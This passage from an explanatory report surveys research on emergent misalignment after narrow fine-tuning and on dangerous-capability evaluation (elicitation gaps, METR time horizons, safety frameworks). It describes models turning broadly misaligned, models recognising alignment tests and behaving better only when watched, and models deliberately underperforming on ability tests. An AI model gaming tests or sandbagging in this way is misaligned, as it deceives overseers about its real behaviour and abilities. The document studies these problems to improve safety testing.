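If the persona explanation is right, the same bad answers should have less effect when the context gives an innocent reason for them, and the model should have some representation of the persona before fine-tuning. If the simplicity explanation is right, it should be hard to find a version of the model that misbehaves only on the narrow task. Both could be true, since an existing persona may make the general rule simple.

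Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. They named the most influential feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

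The researchers also rewarded versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers and read their written reasoning. These models sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or another identity, much more often than models rewarded for good answers did. This is suggestive, but written reasoning may not show what determined an answer.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. The web pages that activated these features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination.

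Nadaf identified persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also caused more misalignment, as one would expect if each subject gave independent evidence of a bad author.

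Other results from the same study are less favourable to the persona explanation. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment didn't separate learning the task from the general change in behaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code had an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues' most important control therefore didn't reproduce in this model's answers, although Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first update to the weights.

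The simplicity explanation has less direct evidence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. They didn't find one, but their search was limited, so such a model may still exist. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study how the base model represents the training data before they compare models to people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that pretraining on more text about well-behaved AI didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. This counts against any version of the persona explanation in which the balance of good and bad characters in the training text decides the outcome.

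Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce misalignment, which is a problem for both explanations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some misalignment in GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, compared with the 4.0% another group had reported for insecure code. Rates this low may therefore reflect a general move away from the model's usual behaviour, and researchers need a control with unusual but harmless data to check this.

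### Changing the training context

Betley and colleagues' educational control suggested a way to prevent the problem, called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learned to do both. When the training prompts told it to speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

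Adding a line to the training prompts describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Irrelevant text didn't help, and neither did a near copy of an effective instruction that left out the part about errors in the code.

Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea mathematically. For a given training answer, the effect of the instruction is

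A = ln p(answer | request with instruction) − ln p(answer | request alone)

where p is the model's probability before fine-tuning. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 1% normally and 50% with the instruction. A is then 3.9, and the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The model already expects the answer, so training has less reason to change its general behaviour.

This also means developers can test instructions before training, by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that brought it out more strongly generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect on the original model's behaviour, so the measurement was no use.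 Small changes in wording could also matter a lot, as when changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

Inoculation is a good test of whether context affects what a model generalises, but it doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The instruction may provide an explanation for the bad answers other than the model's own character. It may also make the narrow rule "misbehave when told to" easy to learn. The result with unpopular tastes seems to fit the persona explanation better, because a malicious assistant has no obvious reason to like bad recorder music. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates such answers with malice anyway. One could check this by measuring whether the instruction makes those answers more probable.

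Later work suggests that inoculated models do learn something like the conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation, mixing good data with the bad, and further training on good data. All three often removed misalignment on standard tests, but it returned when the prompt contained cues related to the bad training examples, though less often than without treatment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that even a system prompt asking for the opposite behaviour could bring the unwanted behaviour back. It found that a prompt was more likely to do this if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation instruction had produced, and that this similarity was a better predictor than the prompt's wording.

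### Could anyone have predicted it?

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find different experimental results. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are less precise than probabilities, but they are better evidence of what the researchers expected than answers given after the results were known.

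These effects are still hard to predict, even though researchers now know about them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a specific problem, such as deception or flattery. It scores forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a case where the problem increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the fine-tuning data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

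A purpose-built system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. It combined four measurements:

- how often the problem had increased in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset encouraged that problem
- how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model showed the problem before fine-tuning

The third was by far the most useful, as one would expect if bad data affect a model's behaviour broadly.

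The problem increased in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew this and always answered "22%" would have an average squared error of about 0.172. The system's error was 0.134, a modest improvement. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions about behaviour. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

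Measurements inside the model may give earlier warnings. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which of them would get misaligned answers afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The score rose above zero with larger shares of bad data.

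All these methods depend on knowing roughly what to look for. Chen and colleagues told their forecasters which problem to consider, and Wang and colleagues chose their feature because it controlled a kind of misalignment they had already seen. Chen and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which a forecaster has to predict whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, including kinds missing from the forecaster's training.

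## Safety tests whose results depend on the prompt

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before deciding what safeguards a release needs. Many of these tests count how many problems a model solves, which depends on the prompt, tools and time the testers give it. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers didn't find a good way to get the model to use it.

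Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, examples, tools or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is what the testers missed:

elicitation gap = best score under any realistic setup − score in the test

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the best possible setup is at least as good as the one the testers used. The bound applies only to the kind of problem tested, and it doesn't hold if the model cheated or had seen the answers in training.

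Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of dangerous problems with one worked example in its prompt, and each doubling of the number of examples adds six percentage points. The developer has decided that 50% would be dangerous.

| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

Testers who stop at four examples report 32% and conclude that the model is well short of the threshold, but the model reaches it when a user puts 32 examples in the prompt. The elicitation gap is at least 18 points, and a longer prompt might widen it. Lu and colleagues' argument that models have no hidden dangerous abilities had the same weakness.

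Running the longer prompts is safer than fitting a line to the testers' first three scores and extending it to 32 examples. If each score came from 100 new problems, the 95% range for that forecast would run from about 25% to 75%. With 2,000 problems per score, it would narrow to about 44% to 56%, but only if the trend stayed straight. Evo2 did much better with long prompts than its early scores implied, and extra examples made the video models worse at some tasks.

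### How much prompts and tools add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five types of enhancement for models that have already been trained: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that calls the model repeatedly and organises its work), choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve the model as much as the enhancement does. If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with ten times the computation, the browser's gain is ten.

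Some enhancements improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost, according to Epoch AI's summary. Setting one up never cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, and often cost less than 0.1% as much. Most didn't make the model more expensive to run, but Epoch AI notes that a few raised that cost by up to about 100 times. These gains came from 2023 models and differed between tasks, so it would be a mistake to multiply them together or apply them to a current model. But they show how a safety test can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

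A much simpler change to the prompt also helps some newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer competition mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy problems, and 51% when the prompt repeated each problem many times. Adding meaningless filler after the problem, such as counting up from one, also raised the score to 51%. A gain that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries.

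A transformer processes the first words of a problem before it has seen the rest. If the prompt repeats the problem, those words in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. Filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. The unusual prompt may also signal that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt's scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

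The earlier *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, so the ability to use filler tokens appeared in later models, apparently without anyone aiming for it. Testers who dropped filler tokens from their procedure after trying them on the older models would have missed the later gain. Simply repeating the prompt seems to help fairly widely. According to vmxd in *Repeat Yourself*, Google researchers compared single and repeated prompts on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and repeated prompts did better in 47 of 70 comparisons and worse in none.

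Six points is a modest gain, and the trick may be unnecessary when a model is allowed to reason at length. The trick matters most in tests of what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, because those tests are meant to find the limit of how much a model can reason in ways human overseers can't read.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR measures agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a curve to the agent's results:

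chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 10 hours and a 20% chance on one that takes 160. H measures task difficulty in human time, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

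The prompt, tools and time limits all affect the data to which METR fits this curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for the task suite METR used in early 2026. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the agent cheated in any run and whether it had enough tokens.

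Each of these choices can change the score. A tight token limit causes failures on tasks the model would have completed with more tokens, and undetected cheating causes failed attempts to be counted as successes. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate prevents staff from tuning the scaffold to the tasks used for the final score. But staff search for a good setup on a small sample, and a full evaluation takes one to two weeks, so the result is still a lower bound on the model's ability.

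Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

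Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

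### Why measurement is getting harder

To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Most tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because timing each one means paying an expert for a week or more. Most of the human times in the November suite are therefore estimates, and the suite has few judgement tasks. Matt Putz of METR says such tasks are especially hard to quantify, and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

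Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the human times by the same factor shifts every model's horizon equally. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

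Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Forecasters who extend a trend line for AI time horizons treat each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people as an equal step. This may mislead them even when the trend is well measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are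 tenfold increases.

High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its staff give them than on METR's original suite. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, whose calculations from internal company data put the real-world horizon at an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give roughly 5 and 11 hours.

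This is consistent with a lower bound, which applies to the tasks in the test. Work inside a company depends on unstated background and is harder to check. Some of the shortfall may also be an elicitation gap, because an employee who types a quick request hasn't spent days choosing a scaffold.

### A forecast revised within weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she had raised her forecast because recent progress looked faster.

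In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below the forecast, but ten months of the year remained. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

The estimate that changed Cotra's mind was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra knew this and put more weight on the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

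November's result suggests that her January forecast wasn't so bad. A working week is about 40 hours, which is her original 80th percentile and less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the November suite contains different tasks, and it is hard to score a forecast when the test changes before the deadline.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons would stay meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. A team can usually divide a month-long software project, but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, a group of them with good records and a manager might complete much larger projects. She thinks this probably won't work fully, but if it works even partly, a model's abilities will depend on how people organise many copies of it, which testing a single agent won't measure.

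### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes recognize when a prompt is a test. This ability is emergent in the broad sense, and it depends on clues in the prompt, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or an obvious temptation to misbehave. The model must also have learned in training what tests look like.

Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. The model's output mentioned a possible test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

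Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, the testers will measure

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

which is less than half the real rate. If the next version recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, and the model looks safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Developers can't read an improvement in such a score correctly unless they also measure recognition.

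A model that recognises an ability test may try harder, or it may deliberately do badly if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests. They can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, suppress those signs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither method guarantees that the model will mistake the test for real use.

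### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

With a prompt, evaluators can only ask a model to show an ability, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model tends to do. Fine-tuning can teach the answer format, reduce refusals and make deliberate underperformance harder to sustain. It can also reveal improvement early, as in Snell and colleagues' forecasts from fine-tuned models. Evaluators have a more direct reason to fine-tune open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also fine-tune them.

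The main objection is that fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of revealing it. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly raised a base model's score on competition mathematics, but it would be odd to say that ordinary users of the base model could already get the higher score. Someone who can only type prompts into a website cannot change the weights and may lack a developer's expert examples.

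To help separate the two explanations, testers could fine-tune a weaker model on the same examples as a control and test both models on new problems. If the weaker model reaches the same score, the examples probably supplied most of the skill. If only the stronger model improves, its pretraining must have contributed something important, although it may also learn faster.

The right test depends on who might misuse the model. Suppose a model scores 15% with a plain prompt, 35% with the best prompt and tools, and 60% after fine-tuning. The relevant score is 35% for a service that allows only prompts and 60% for a model with downloadable weights. A developer planning to release the weights later should use the higher score from the start, because a release can't be undone.

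Fine-tuning doesn't give an upper limit on a model's abilities either. It can damage them, as when training on Basque alone harmed Llama 2's in-context learning, and some dangerous tasks have no good training examples. Testers also need the original model to predict how it will behave once released. The fine-tuned copy is a poor guide because narrow training, or even a few examples in a prompt, can change a model's general behaviour.

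### What safety frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. The methods it lists include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its prompts, scaffolding, tools and the amount of computation it uses when it runs. At a minimum, testers have to match both what realistic misusers could achieve and the tools and scaffolding that the developer expects people to use.

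When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. In the invented example with a 50% threshold, a developer who thinks better prompts and tools could add 15 points should act when its own test result reaches 35%. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so it depends on the developer's estimate.

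To give such estimates a better empirical basis, METR (2024) measured how much OpenAI's further training and modest extra elicitation improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR reasoned that the margin has to cover both the developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and any improvements outsiders make, especially if somebody steals the weights. Those experiments are too old to supply a margin for current models, and a developer would need to repeat them for each generation of models.

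Company frameworks have similar provisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing with the most capable settings and with a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Developers have sometimes added protections to a model when tests didn't settle whether it was dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done this. OpenAI did so with GPT-5, for instance, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people create biological weapons.

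A safety test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A high score can show that the model has a dangerous ability, but the model may still have that ability if it scores low. Before relying on a low score, the developer has to decide how much effort to find the ability is enough.

Some rules also require forecasts. Under the Code, developers estimate when they expect to build a model that passes the next risk level, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. A threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy also covers forecasts. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power.

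In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR had just finished an investigation inside the company. According to Newsroom America's summary, the investigation found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted version, read the same evidence and policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.
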